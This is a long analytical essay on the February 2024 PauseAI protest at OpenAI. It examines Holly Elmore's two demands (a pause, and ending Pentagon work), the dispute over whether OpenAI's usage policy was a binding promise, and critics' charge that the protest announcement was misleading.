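Elmore discussed the coming protest with Michaël Trazzi on The Inside View, in a live Twitter conversation that listeners could join. It almost certainly took place between 16 and 31 January 2024. They talked about OpenAI's work for the Pentagon, which Bloomberg reported on 16 January, and Elmore said she had not yet written anything for the protest. By 31 January Samin was objecting to the phrase "taking the Pentagon as a client" in one of Elmore's tweets, and the announcement used the same phrase.

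She had already chosen the date, and had chosen OpenAI because it was the leading developer. She thought her earlier protests had been too elaborate, with news pegs, long documentation and a message written for each occasion, and she wanted this one to be simpler. Then the military story broke and gave this protest a news peg too.

Trazzi asked whether there was anything short of a full pause that she would like OpenAI to agree to. Elmore had trouble answering. She said she usually came up with such a demand, but it felt "very performative" because she knew the company would refuse. She could suggest only that OpenAI be more accountable for its charter.

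A listener named Max then asked whether rolling back the involvement with the Pentagon would count as a small ask. Elmore first thought of asking for a promise not to work on weapons, but realised that OpenAI had already made one. She called Max's idea a "great suggestion". Max added that she could also promote a pause and international cooperation if she had "extra words". Elmore later wrote that she had thought a lot about the issue before settling on the demand, so Max may not deserve all the credit.

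Before the announcement, Max had summed up the Pentagon demand as a return to how things were a few weeks earlier. That would have restored the ban on military use, but it would not necessarily have ended the work with DARPA, because OpenAI joined the AI Cyber Challenge while the ban was still in force. In the announcement, the organisers went much further and told OpenAI to end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients at all, though OpenAI could still have agreed to this.

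### The reasoning behind two demands

Elmore never set out her reasons in one place. Her remarks in interviews and online add up to roughly this argument:

1. Journalists need a recent event before they will report on a protest.
2. A conflict with a named company gets more coverage than a message to a summit.
3. A limited demand makes the protesters look reasonable.
4. People who notice the protest because of the limited demand will also hear about the pause.

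This reasoning assumes that the purpose of a protest is to get coverage, and Elmore mostly agreed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* (2024), a podcast interview recorded a few days before the protest, she said that technology journalists had been writing about AI risk for a long time but the issue had lacked a human face, so even a small protest got far more attention than its size would suggest. People kept sharing the photographs afterwards, many of them to make fun of the protesters. One of her favourite comments on a picture of her first protest was "raised in the dark on soy". She didn't much mind the mockery, because it still spread the idea of pausing.

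Elmore's own protests of 2023 don't fit well with the idea that journalists need a recent event. The October protest was more closely tied to current news, because the AI Safety Summit was coming up, but the one at Meta got more press. If reporters were already looking for a reason to write about Meta, as Elmore suspected, then a protest can itself be the recent event, as long as its subject already interests them. OpenAI's military work already interested reporters in early 2024. The policy change was a month old when the protest took place, but VentureBeat still used it to explain why people were there.

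However, a big news story does not necessarily bring a big crowd. In 2026, OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon became a public relations crisis, and about three dozen people protested at its San Francisco headquarters, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. The protest was spontaneous, and more notice might have brought more people. Still, "dozens" had come in 2024, when OpenAI had disclosed much more limited military work.

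The point about named companies is more plausible, though it is based on the same two protests. But it is a reason to protest at OpenAI, which Elmore had decided to do before the news broke. A protest there that demanded only a pause would have had an equally clear opponent.

Elmore agreed that a small request made her look reasonable to the people around her, but she was less comfortable with what that implied. She told the Future of Life Institute podcast that her position was moderate but uncompromising, and that she was not telling companies "if you do this little thing, I'll be happy with you". She could still welcome a concession without treating it as enough, and she told VentureBeat that she would be "so happy" if OpenAI ended its relationship with the military.

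However, Elmore expected OpenAI to refuse. A demand can still be worth making in that case if the protesters keep up the pressure until refusing hurts the company. Trazzi asked her about something like this, with people returning every day until OpenAI gave up its military work. She thought that repeated protests could be great, and that even one person standing outside for long enough might do some good. But she was organising a single evening, which gave OpenAI little reason to change its plans. The small ask was therefore mainly for onlookers, which is probably what she meant by "performative".

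The demand also probably did not look moderate to everyone. Taken literally, it would have stopped OpenAI from helping DARPA repair flaws in open-source software. Samin thought this work was beneficial, and someone who fears that AI will make cyberattacks easier might well want more of it.

A yes from OpenAI would also have been a problem, because the company could have dropped its modest work for the Pentagon, taken credit for listening to its critics and gone on building AGI as before. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, raised the objection that protests and public criticism push companies to look safe instead of being safe. Elmore responded mostly by talking about regulation, arguing that companies at least have to follow outside rules, whereas safety work they choose for themselves can turn into public relations. That is a fair answer when the demand is for a law, but the small ask was for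 a voluntary concession.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that attention carries over from the small ask to the pause. Elmore said on The Inside View that she had never recruited anyone new with a small ask, or got anyone's attention with one through a newspaper article. She said people had always been drawn by the general idea of pausing. She was in a good position to know, although she had organised only two protests by then. A small ask could also have helped without her noticing. If an editor ran an article because of the small ask, a reader who joined because of its paragraph on pausing would never have mentioned its paragraph on Meta's weights.

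Elmore expected most onlookers to come away knowing only about the pause. Readers of VentureBeat at least learned about it, since the site quoted her call for "a global, indefinite pause". But the announcement had focused on the Pentagon demand, so Samin was confused to hear her describe that demand as the small one. In the version he quoted, the slogan, the first paragraph and the only stated demand are all about the Pentagon. The later paragraphs describe the dangers of AI and AGI without asking for a pause. Anyone who decided to come after reading it could reasonably have thought that military work was the main subject.

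### Supporters of one demand and not the other

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, had been to an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one. He explained in the comments on Samin's post that he found the publicity misleading and saw little reason to think that OpenAI's engagement with the military made an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, much more likely. He also would not have counted a reversal as progress against that risk.

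He also felt that the organisers were counting his support for a pause in AI development as opposition to military contracts, which he had not agreed to. If he went to a protest for a pause, he wrote, people could use his presence as "social proof" that OpenAI should give in on "some other random controversy".

Elmore's own standards for choosing demands give Habryka some support. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, she imagined a law requiring developers to pay every contributor to their training data, which might make large language models too expensive to build. She thought such a law could be good if it led to a pause, but she would not promote it because it would not make clear that she objected to the danger of the technology itself. A demand that OpenAI abandon a cybersecurity project seems to have the same fault, since a listener could agree with it completely without learning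 anything about why AGI might be dangerous.

She replied to Habryka that the organisers were worried about later work on weapons and saw cybersecurity as a first step towards it. She thought the start of military work was "a good specific development to call attention to" and to ask OpenAI to reverse. In a reply to Samin, she argued that advocates have little space and have to be understood by many kinds of people. She thought that if she had written for the tastes of LessWrong's readers, almost nobody else would have understood the message or paid attention to it.

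These replies give the Pentagon demand some connection to dangerous AI, at least for people who count AI weapons among the dangers. She never directly answered the complaint about borrowed support. The organisers also linked the demands by arguing that a company willing to rewrite its limits could not be trusted with AGI. Habryka rejected this too, because he did not think the usage policy had ever been a commitment.

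Elmore could have drawn a better answer from what she told Docker about her movement. She wanted a diverse coalition whose only membership requirement was wanting a pause. Some supporters cared only about extinction and others about jobs or biased algorithms, and they argued over what the campaign should emphasise. She thought one of the great strengths of a pause was that it would prevent every kind of harm from AI that had not happened yet. That includes harm from future military AI, so on this view the Pentagon was not a random controversy.

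But her membership rule is also a reason against making the small demand. Someone who wants a pause and is glad that OpenAI is helping DARPA secure software meets her only requirement for membership. That person could not have joined the protest on 12 February without seeming to oppose the DARPA work.

People could partly avoid being misrepresented by bringing their own signs. Samin brought one he had designed, after asking Elmore the day before whether she minded it. She told him she liked the sentiment. He encouraged others to come as well, because they could communicate something accurate whatever the announcement said. But individual signs are easily lost in a news report. VentureBeat wrote of a "collective" with a clear message, against both AGI and further military ties. The few pro-Palestinian activists who came because of military AI likewise added to a crowd calling for an end to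 AGI development, whatever they thought about AGI.

Nobody knows whether the second demand made the crowd larger or smaller. It seems to have attracted those three or four activists, but it put off Habryka and a housemate of Samin's, who stopped wanting to go after hearing what OpenAI was actually doing for the Pentagon. Three participants Samin spoke to the next day would have been happy to come to a more general protest about OpenAI's race to build AGI, so they probably would have come without the military demand. These are only a handful of people, and most of the information comes from one critic. The housemate objected to how the organisers had described the work, so a clearer announcement might have avoided that objection without dropping the demand.

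### The effect on OpenAI's staff

Elmore also wanted to make a job at OpenAI less respectable, and the Pentagon demand may have helped with this. Employees may find it easier to agree with the protesters about military contracts than about a pause, because they can argue against the contracts at work and keep their jobs without having to doubt the main thing their company does.

Some of what Elmore told the Future of Life Institute podcast fits Trazzi's worry that protests would only harden the staff. When the idea of a pause became prominent in 2023, many safety researchers at AI companies were more positive about it than she expected. But in a couple of cases she saw people at the companies suddenly decide that the danger was smaller than they had thought. She believed the prospect of a pause had threatened their comfortable position, which came with pay of between $300,000 and $1 million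 a year and the admiration of the AI safety community.

If Elmore was right, the call for a pause had made these people less worried about AI, which is roughly what Trazzi feared. They said instead that working alongside real experts had reassured them. Elmore found it suspicious that they had not mentioned this before the open letter. It isn't possible to tell which explanation is correct from two or so cases seen from outside.

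Trazzi had cited the staff's behaviour in the board crisis, but at least one employee signed the letter supporting Altman out of caution rather than a wish for OpenAI to go faster. This person, a safety employee who had spoken to Elmore, reasoned that if the staff all moved to Microsoft, it would need a safety team too, and things would be worse without one. Elmore doubted, however, that the crisis had shown the employees to be powerful. She thought Altman had manipulated them, though she stressed that she knew no more than the public did. That makes them a less promising target for a protest, because people who mostly follow their chief executive are unlikely to overrule him because protesters ask them to.

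According to KVIA, a Texas television station, some OpenAI employees publicly expressed frustration in 2026 over a new contract with the Pentagon. A current employee said that many colleagues recognised the need to support the government while the United States competed with China, but felt that OpenAI had rushed such an important contract. Within days Altman announced changes meant to rule out surveillance more clearly. The employees' frustration suggests that Elmore had picked an issue that OpenAI's staff could care about. But their reported complaint was much milder than her demand, and the contract gave them enough reason to object even without protests.

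Elmore did not claim to know whether her protests had changed any employee's mind. Someone might have walked out of Meta's office during the September protest and left the company within a year, she said, and that could be quite an important result, but it would be hard to be sure of it. She could, however, observe the press coverage and the spread of the photographs.

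## Whether a usage policy is a promise

The organisers used one sentence to connect OpenAI's military work with AGI. If the company's "ethical and safety boundaries can be revised out of convenience", they wrote in the announcement, it "cannot be trusted". Elmore drew the conclusion on the evening of the protest, when she told VentureBeat that self-governance was not enough and AI companies needed outside regulation. In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

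1. The ban on military use was a limit that OpenAI had set for itself.
2. OpenAI dropped the limit because it had become inconvenient.
3. A company that drops its own limits for that reason can't be trusted to restrain itself, least of all with AGI.
4. So somebody outside the company has to set the limits.

Elmore's other example, the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, better illustrates an internal check failing under pressure. The directors were separate people with legal power over Altman, and they used it. Nobody had comparable power over the usage policy, which OpenAI could rewrite whenever it liked.

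The second step is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI told Engadget that it was already working with DARPA when it changed the policy, and rewriting a rule to fit existing work does look like convenience. But a rule that might stop a company from helping to repair open-source software is arguably a bad rule, and a careful company would change it too. Critics of the protest mostly disputed the first step.

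### Whom the policy binds

In the comments on Samin's post, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong argued that the organisers had the relationship backwards, because terms of service are nearly always a commitment by users to a company. LessWrong's own terms ask users not to send too many automated requests too quickly, but Habryka did not think this obliged him to block everyone who did. He had made exceptions for search engines and for people building sites such as GreaterWrong, which displays LessWrong's posts in a different format.

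He is right about the legal form. Klyman explains that developers make these policies binding by writing them into licences or terms of service, and can then limit or close the accounts of users who break them. The policies also shift responsibility for risky uses, including legal liability, from the developer to the user. OpenAI's old policy fits this description. It set out only what the company "may" do about violations, so it gave OpenAI grounds to refuse military users but did not require it to.

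A company may struggle to enforce its usage policy even against its own customers. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that American courts would reliably enforce such terms. A licence is normally enforceable through copyright, since anyone who copies the work without following the terms infringes the owner's rights. But AI companies probably have no copyright in what their models produce, and perhaps none in the models' weights. They would then have to rely on contract law, and some courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright does not protect. Courts are probably more likely to enforce rules against harmful uses than rules against competitors, but when Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had only suspended accounts and had not sought damages or a court order to enforce either kind of rule.

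This matters less for OpenAI than for a company that releases its model weights, because OpenAI can cut off a customer without going to court, though it still has to notice the violation and want to act on it.

Habryka's account leaves out that the usage policies influenced what OpenAI built as well as what customers could do with it. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Klyman quotes, the company removed from the training data some material that violated the policies and trained the model to refuse certain requests. The report's example is erotic content, however, and Klyman mentions no similar filtering for military use.

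### Whether a separate contract was always possible

Samin went further than Habryka, arguing that the old policy would not have stopped OpenAI even from developing weapons for the Pentagon, because it applied only to the publicly available service. It was unclear whether Pentagon staff could sign up on the website, but he thought nothing prevented OpenAI and the Pentagon from making a separate agreement. If so, deleting the ban did not change what OpenAI was free to do.

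Klyman's point about custom contracts gives this some support, as do the Pentagon's later demands. According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, the Pentagon wanted to use the technology for "all lawful uses", which would leave OpenAI unable to add its own restrictions. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon hoped for a model that would refuse very little, whereas the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help rank targets for drone strikes.

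OpenAI's statements count against Samin's argument. If separate agreements were exempt, OpenAI should have had little doubt that it could work with DARPA, yet it said the old policy was unclear on this. Samin could answer that the doubt was about the teams in DARPA's competition, who were using OpenAI's models and so were arguably customers. But OpenAI also said it had changed the policy so that it could discuss national security projects, which suggests that the ban had been hindering its own deals, if only because they would have looked bad.

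Further evidence comes from June 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced a pilot programme for the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. It said every use had to be consistent with its usage policies, a condition that would have made no sense if those policies had still banned military use. OpenAI was presumably free to leave the condition out, so Samin may well be right about what the company could legally have done in 2023. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have signed an openly military contract while forbidding military use to everyone else on its website.

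### What other people could expect

A rule that binds only one side can still give other people a reason to rely on it. Suppose a landlord bans smoking in a block of flats. The ban applies to the tenants, and the landlord may be free to lift it, but someone who moved in for the clean air could fairly complain if the landlord lifted it without telling anyone.

LessWrong's limit on automated requests is a poor comparison because it mainly protects the site's own servers, so Habryka's site bears most of the risk when he makes an exception. OpenAI had listed military use among activities with a high risk of physical harm, and most of the people at risk would have been neither its staff nor its customers.

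Outsiders and at least one insider described the ban as OpenAI's own position. In 2023 The Intercept called the policy a list of ethical lines the company would not cross and business it would not pursue. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on the military rules, recalls "a complete prohibition on military use" when she joined in 2021. Her paper, *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, does not state whether the prohibition covered contracts OpenAI itself might sign, which is the point in dispute.

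Klyman suggests that some firms may publish their policies partly as public relations, since an unenforced policy places no burden on them. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of military technology, told The Intercept in 2023 that ethics guidelines create "hostages to fortune", meaning statements that may later be used against whoever made them. If the ban improved OpenAI's reputation, a claim that the ban only ever covered customers would be less convincing.

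But people could not reasonably expect the ban to last for ever, since OpenAI had revised its policies before and companies have to be able to correct their rules. They could fairly expect OpenAI to announce that it was dropping the ban and explain why, which it did only after a journalist noticed. Shoker makes a similar complaint about the whole industry, arguing that AI companies keep their military policies vague and change them often so that their leaders can preserve "optionality", and that they owe the public and their own employees a much franker account of what they allow. This criticism of OpenAI is milder than the one in the announcement and easier to defend.

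Elmore gave up part of the argument after the protest. She told Habryka that, because she had earlier confused the usage policy with the charter, she might have kept treating the policy as a commitment even after correcting the announcement. She also said that some of the language assumed OpenAI was being hypocritical, and that she would have removed it if she had been thinking more clearly. She did not say which lines she meant, but the sentence about trust is an obvious candidate.

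She kept the demand, which she thought did not depend on which document OpenAI had changed. That is consistent, since someone can object to military work without thinking it breaks a promise. But the military work was a reason to distrust OpenAI with AGI because it broke a promise. Without the broken promise, the organisers needed another connection between military work and that distrust, such as the fear that harmless military work would lead to weapons.

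### OpenAI's models at the Pentagon in 2023

OpenAI's conduct while the ban was in force is better evidence in this dispute than the form of the document. In May 2023, OpenAI refused to tell The Intercept how it would enforce the ban. This supports Habryka's view, because a company that regarded the ban as its own promise could have answered easily. It also supports Elmore's conclusion. Eight months before OpenAI removed the ban, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the company's silence revealed "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves".

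OpenAI was not unusual in this. Klyman notes that Google had disclosed taking no enforcement action at all under its policy for generative AI.

The armed forces could also get OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Offers OpenAI’s GPT-4 Model to US Government Customers* (2023), published on 7 June, reported that Microsoft was making GPT-4 and GPT-3 available on Azure Government, its cloud service for American agencies. The next day, a Defense Department spokesperson discussed the department's plans with DefenseScoop, whose *AI models will soon be trained with data from Pentagon’s technical information* reported that the Defense Technical Information Center, which stores government-funded research, was going to experiment with the service. The Intercept (2024) also dates Microsoft's first sales of GPT-4 to defence customers to June 2023. OpenAI's ban stayed in place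 for another seven months.

In March 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarised the report. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that its service had become available to the US government that year under Microsoft's own terms, but did not say when the Pentagon got access. The service was not approved for top secret work until 2025.

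The arrangement was less secretive than the word "workaround" suggests, since the Pentagon had discussed its plans with a reporter. Microsoft was also open about the legal position, saying that its own policies would apply if the Pentagon used OpenAI's tools through a Microsoft contract, according to The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024).

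That article describes a training seminar for the Defense Department in October 2023. A Microsoft employee proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, which are command-and-control software used to coordinate operations such as artillery fire. Microsoft said the proposal had not gone beyond an idea. OpenAI said it had no part in the pitch and had sold the Defense Department no tools. But OpenAI was among the firms that presented at the seminar on what they could offer the Pentagon, and its policy still banned military use at the time.

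Research on usage policies helps explain how the ban and the sales could coexist. Henderson and Lemley point out that terms of service bind, at most, the parties who deal with the AI company. Here the Pentagon was dealing with Microsoft. Klyman found that cloud providers have their own policies, which do not quite match those of the developers whose models they sell, and saw little evidence that the providers had built tools to enforce the developers' rules. OpenAI might have been able to make Microsoft pass the ban on to its customers, but agreements between such companies are usually private, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI tried or had the right to insist.

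The episode mostly supports Samin. He had in mind a direct contract with OpenAI, whereas the Pentagon went through a reseller, but the public policy was no obstacle in either case. The episode also casts doubt on the announcement's account, in which OpenAI first deleted the ban and then took the Pentagon as a client. It makes the organisers' demand look less effective too, because the armed forces might still have bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft even if OpenAI had turned away every military client.

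It supports Elmore on a different point. She had asked VentureBeat what these policies were for if they didn't stop OpenAI from doing whatever it wanted, and the ban had not even kept the company's models away from the Pentagon. The organisers could have made this argument in February 2024, since DefenseScoop's report was already eight months old, but the announcement did not mention Microsoft.

### From company rules to law

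The two objections are awkward in one respect for the people who raised them. If the usage policy never bound OpenAI, the company broke no promise, but there was also no limit on its military work that anyone could rely on. Someone who wants such a limit has more reason to look for it outside the company. Elmore could therefore have accepted everything Habryka and Samin said about the policy and kept her conclusion.

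Henderson and Lemley reach a similar conclusion, though they have no interest in a pause. They think legislators should decide which uses of AI to restrict, partly because it is so doubtful that courts would enforce private terms, and partly because companies also use those terms to hold back competitors and researchers.

This solution is hard to apply to military use because the government that would write the law is also the customer. A contract for "all lawful uses" already leaves the law as the only limit. Shoker warns that officials have often reinterpreted the law or exploited its gaps, and cites the Obama administration leaving some civilians out of its count of people killed by drone strikes. Congress could therefore regulate the development of AGI, which was Elmore's main concern, and still leave the Pentagon free to use OpenAI's models much as it liked.

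## Whether the announcement misled people

On 13 February 2024, the day after the protest, Samin published his criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Elmore and others replied in the comments. They misunderstood each other for a while because there were two complaints. The first was that the organisers had wrongly written in early publicity that OpenAI had changed its charter. The second was that in the corrected version they wrote that OpenAI was taking the Pentagon as a client, without saying what the work was. The organisers also misquoted OpenAI's usage policy, a smaller problem that is easy to check.

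### The charter error

Elmore wrote the press release weeks before the protest. By her account, she quoted OpenAI's charter early in the draft and then started calling the usage policy the "charter" too. Her proofreaders missed the slip because the sentences still made sense. She also made the mistake out loud in several places, and hearing herself repeat it half convinced her that OpenAI had broken a much more serious rule than it had.

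She was horrified when she noticed the error, because she could have slandered OpenAI. Companies often revise their terms for customers, but a company that rewrote its statement of purpose to take on military work would be giving up its declared mission. She spent hours tracking down the places where she had made the error and the people who might have repeated it. She also told the protesters' group chat, but she couldn't reach people who had only seen a flyer or a public listing. PauseAI has since corrected the word in the online announcement and added a footnote admitting the error.

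Samin accepted that this was an honest mistake and that Elmore had corrected it, but he complained that the rest of the paragraph had stayed the same. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong also thought Elmore should have reframed the whole event, but he sympathised, writing that running a protest takes a kind of courage and defiance that is hard to combine with rethinking the message. Elmore said she was busy with logistics, panicked, and wanted the wrong word gone immediately. She said she would have sent a fully revised press release if someone had handed her one.

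### The misquoted policy

In the corrected announcement, the organisers put the phrase "activities that have a high chance of causing harm" in quotation marks, as if OpenAI had written it. The wording in OpenAI's February 2023 policy was "activity that has high risk of physical harm". The Intercept quoted the policy's wording when it reported the deletion. The same wording appears in an appendix to Rivera and colleagues' wargame study, where they copied out the relevant rules to check that their experiments complied with them.

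The organisers' phrase "physical harm" was probably a paraphrase that somebody put in quotation marks. This hurt them, because "physical harm" sounds more like war than "harm" does. They also misquoted the charter's definition of AGI two paragraphs later, which suggests that nobody checked the quotations against the originals.

The announcement did not mention that OpenAI still banned the use of its AI for weapons. Someone who read only the announcement could easily have concluded that OpenAI no longer prohibited any dangerous uses.

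### "The Pentagon as a client"

A forum user called Jason examined the paragraph most carefully. He imagined knowing almost nothing about AI safety, receiving a flyer with this text, and later learning that the work was only on open-source cybersecurity and perhaps on preventing suicide among veterans. He wrote that he would feel significantly misled and would probably stop listening to the organisation. He would also think slightly better of OpenAI, and worry slightly less about AI, than if he had never seen the flyer.

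Jason argued that the organisers didn't disclose what the work was, and that an ordinary reader who hears that a company works for the Pentagon will assume something more traditionally military than repairing open-source software. The order of the sentences made this worse. The organisers first described a deleted rule about harm, "military and warfare", and gave the Pentagon news in the next sentence, which began with "Then". Because they said nothing specific about the new client, readers would assume the work involved the harmful activities they had just read about. Jason accepted that a flyer has to be short, but he thought the nature of the work was too important to omit. His analysis was the same whether OpenAI had changed its charter or its usage policy.

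Samin had some evidence that people read it this way. The day after the protest, he talked to three participants who were surprised to hear what OpenAI was doing for the Pentagon. He also reported that some protesters who had familiarised themselves with the details agreed that the publicity was deceptive. But these are one participant's reports, from conversations in which he was explaining his own criticism, and three people out of dozens are too few to show how common the misunderstanding was. He also told the three that the new policy had not affected OpenAI's ability to make separate agreements with the military. That claim is disputed, and it may have caused part of their surprise.

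Samin wrote that the protest "went mostly well", that most participants were doing a great job and that most of the signs weren't clearly wrong. He wouldn't have objected if the organisers had gone back to their original plan of a general protest against OpenAI.

He proposed a test for publicity of this kind. As people learn more about the situation, they should become more likely to support the protest, and if they become less likely to, something is wrong with the message. This is a good way to find a damaging omission, but it needs limits, because almost any fact about a protest will put somebody off. Some people who wanted a pause might have stayed at home if they had known that Sam Kirchner opposed AGI even if it were safe, but it would be odd to call the announcement misleading for not dwelling on that. The test works better for facts that bear directly on the main accusation, as the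 purpose of the Pentagon work clearly does.

Samin's summary left out some facts that make OpenAI look worse. He wrote that OpenAI was only working on cybersecurity tools and talking about veterans. But Bloomberg Law had reported "a number of projects including cybersecurity capabilities", and Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* didn't rule out others either. On 31 January a senior Pentagon official announced that the department was preparing a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenAI and expected to sign it within a few months, as Roaten (2024) reported for Janes, a defence publisher. Under such agreements, the government and a company typically share staff, equipment and results, and the government doesn't pay the company. Neither the organisers nor Samin mentioned the planned agreement.

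Samin also wrote that OpenAI had changed the policy mostly to make it more readable. By then The Washington Times (2024) had reported that OpenAI rewrote its rules so that its work with the Defense Department could proceed, amid confusion about whether that work broke them. The organisers were therefore right to connect the deletion with the Pentagon, though they had the order wrong, since the work had started first. A reader who knew all this might have worried less about weapons than the announcement encouraged, but been more suspicious of OpenAI than Samin was.

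The word "client" is also doubtful, because a client normally pays. Samin thought the sentence was technically true, but in the known cybersecurity project OpenAI was helping the competitors in a public contest, and later in 2024 it said it had not sold the Defense Department any tools. A reader who pictured a large contract was wrong about the money as well as the purpose.

### Elmore's replies

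Elmore told Jason that she had probably suffered from the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining not knowing something you know well. It hadn't occurred to her that people would assume the work involved combat or weapons. Her proofreaders were just as immersed in the subject, and none of them warned her.

This account convincingly explains how Elmore came to write the sentence, but is less convincing about why it stayed. Samin says that on 31 January, twelve days before the protest, he told her that people without the context might take "the Pentagon as a client" to mean help with military offensives. He contrasted it with a description that named the cybersecurity work and added that nothing in OpenAI's governance would stop it from working on weapons. Elmore explains that she found his criticisms confusing. She thought he was mainly arguing that the military work was harmless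 because it was cybersecurity, or asking for more detail than a short text could hold, and she disagreed with both points.

She also replied that advocates have little space, and she thought adding that this particular military work might be good would only confuse readers.

She also said that the details didn't affect her objection, because even benign military work was "a foot in the door". Her position is consistent, but readers had to decide whether they shared it. Someone who opposes all military work would have come to the protest either way, but people who oppose only AI weapons needed to know that OpenAI still banned them and that the known work was on something else. Habryka thought the publicity relied on a feeling that the military is bad because weapons are bad, although cybersecurity is far from what most people object to about military work.

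### The paragraph with the missing facts

The claim about space is easy to test. The organisers' paragraph about the Pentagon has 92 words, not counting the slogan above it. This version also has 92:

> On January 10th, OpenAI dropped "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses without announcing it. It still bans weapons development. It has since confirmed that it is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity tools and discussing ways to prevent suicide among veterans. We object even to this work because it could lead to more. A company that dropped one limit this way could also drop its ban on weapons. On February 12th, we will call on OpenAI to end its work with the Pentagon and turn away all military clients.

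So there was enough space, mostly from shortening the description of the deleted rule and leaving out the reference to TIME. The new version doesn't include a concession that the cybersecurity work is good, which was the addition Elmore thought would confuse people. It also includes an argument she was already making. She said that in other communications she had mentioned that OpenAI still prohibited weapons, and had asked how anyone could know that the next change wouldn't allow them.

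The demand still follows from the reasons given, but it is much less attractive. In the original paragraph, the organisers seemed to be asking a company to stop helping an army fight. In this one, they are asking it to stop repairing software and to drop a conversation about suicide because of what might come later. Many people who accept that argument in general would hesitate to apply it here.

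This suggests that leaving out these facts made the organisers' case look stronger, whether or not they intended it. If they found the honest version too weak, they could have changed the demand, for example by asking OpenAI to promise to go no further than cybersecurity, or to give public notice before loosening its rules on military use again. Either request would have been smaller and harder for OpenAI to dismiss.

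A comment in the thread suggested another way to check a draft, borrowed from legal work. The writer looks for a true and fair reply an opponent could make that would leave some reasonable readers feeling misled by the draft. For the original paragraph, OpenAI's January statement to The Washington Times would be such a reply. The company said that it did not allow its tools to be used to "harm people" or "develop weapons", and that its work with DARPA was meant to secure open-source software. Someone who read this after the flyer would have reason to feel tricked, but the rewritten paragraph above already includes the main points.

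Jason thought campaigners had more to lose from this than companies. He argued that if readers decide both sides are spinning the facts, they will most likely do nothing, which benefits the more powerful side. Supporters of AI also have more money to spend on publicity.

### Misleading or deceptive

Samin called the messaging "deceptive" in the title of his post. A commenter asked him to change the title because "deception requires a deceiver". Jason chose not to use the word because it implies a judgement about the author's intent. A statement that leaves readers with a false impression is misleading, but it is deceptive only if somebody intended that.

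The corrected paragraph was misleading by this definition. Jason's analysis is hard to dispute when read next to the text. Elmore told him she was chagrined at having miscommunicated, but she denied having deceived anyone.

Samin answered that he was mainly accusing the effective altruism community as a whole, because some of its members knew the facts, the community expected to benefit if the public had a false impression, and nobody prevented it. He argued that a community, like an organisation, can be deceptive even if each member has an excuse. But the comparison is weak. A company has managers whose job is to bring together what its employees know and approve what it publishes, so it makes sense to hold the company responsible when they fail. No one approves announcements on behalf of effective altruism, and most people in it had probably never seen this one. Another commenter objected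 that readers would take "deceptive" as a remark about somebody's character, whatever Samin meant by it.

He also thought the organisers might have understood the problem and kept the wording because it suited them. The warning on 31 January is the best evidence for this, but there is more evidence against it. Elmore told other audiences that OpenAI still banned weapons, which someone trying to create a false impression would have avoided. The misquotation made the old policy sound milder than it was. The organisers also missed facts that would have helped them, such as the planned research agreement and Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to the government. This looks more like haste than a plan. Still, after the warning Elmore had the information she needed to see the problem, so it seems fair to call the final wording careless.

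### Who should check a protest's claims

Samin mainly asked the community to design "mechanisms" to stop this from happening again. He suggested stronger norms against acting alone, and thought that other people might have talked the organisers out of the announcement if they had looked into it. In the comments he added that the checks need not be run centrally or cover the whole community. Organisations that specialise in AI could do some of the checking, or campaigners could have outsiders check the facts in the final version of a text, including any late edits.

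He argued that misleading people is wrong even when someone calculates that it will do more good than harm. He compared that kind of calculation to the thinking behind the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism and went to prison for fraud. The principle is reasonable, but the comparison applies only if the organisers weighed the benefits of misleading people and chose to do it, and he could not establish that they did.

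A user named JWS called the affair "a massive storm in a teacup". JWS asked whether Samin wanted the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs events and the forum, to scan every press release from every related group. JWS thought that communities enforce their norms by arguing about them in public until people change what they do, and that this was already happening.

Elmore rejected the idea outright for PauseAI US. She replied that the group was not an effective altruism organisation and neither needed nor wanted that community's approval. Her own involvement in effective altruism, she said, did not bind the group to its norms. But she said she had fallen short of her own standard of accuracy and would hold PauseAI US to that standard too.

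Elmore was right that the effective altruism community should not have authority over PauseAI US. The group was trying to build a movement among the general public, and many of its volunteers had no connection with effective altruism. It would be strange for a small community, some of whose members worked at the AI companies, to have a veto over protests against those companies. But any campaign owes accuracy to the people who read its flyers. A group can also show its drafts to outsiders without giving them power over it, so most of what Samin described in the comments is compatible with Elmore's reply.

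After the protest, Elmore decided that her first employee would review all communications, because someone very familiar with the campaign's work could catch mistakes like the one about the charter. That would probably have worked for the charter, since catching the misquotations only required comparing the drafts with OpenAI's policy and charter. But it might not have helped with "the Pentagon as a client", a problem she and her proofreaders had missed because they knew the subject too well. A lawyer in the thread described having the same difficulty with briefs on niche topics. Immediate colleagues share much of the writer's background, so the lawyer recommended also showing drafts to generalists or to specialists in other fields, and asking what they had understood.

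JWS's public argument had a more limited effect. It got Elmore to explain what she had meant and say what she would have changed, but only after the protest, and on a forum that most people who saw the flyers would never read. PauseAI still has the paragraph on its website. When it added a note about Kirchner in November 2025, it left the sentence about the Pentagon unchanged.

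## How the press described the protest

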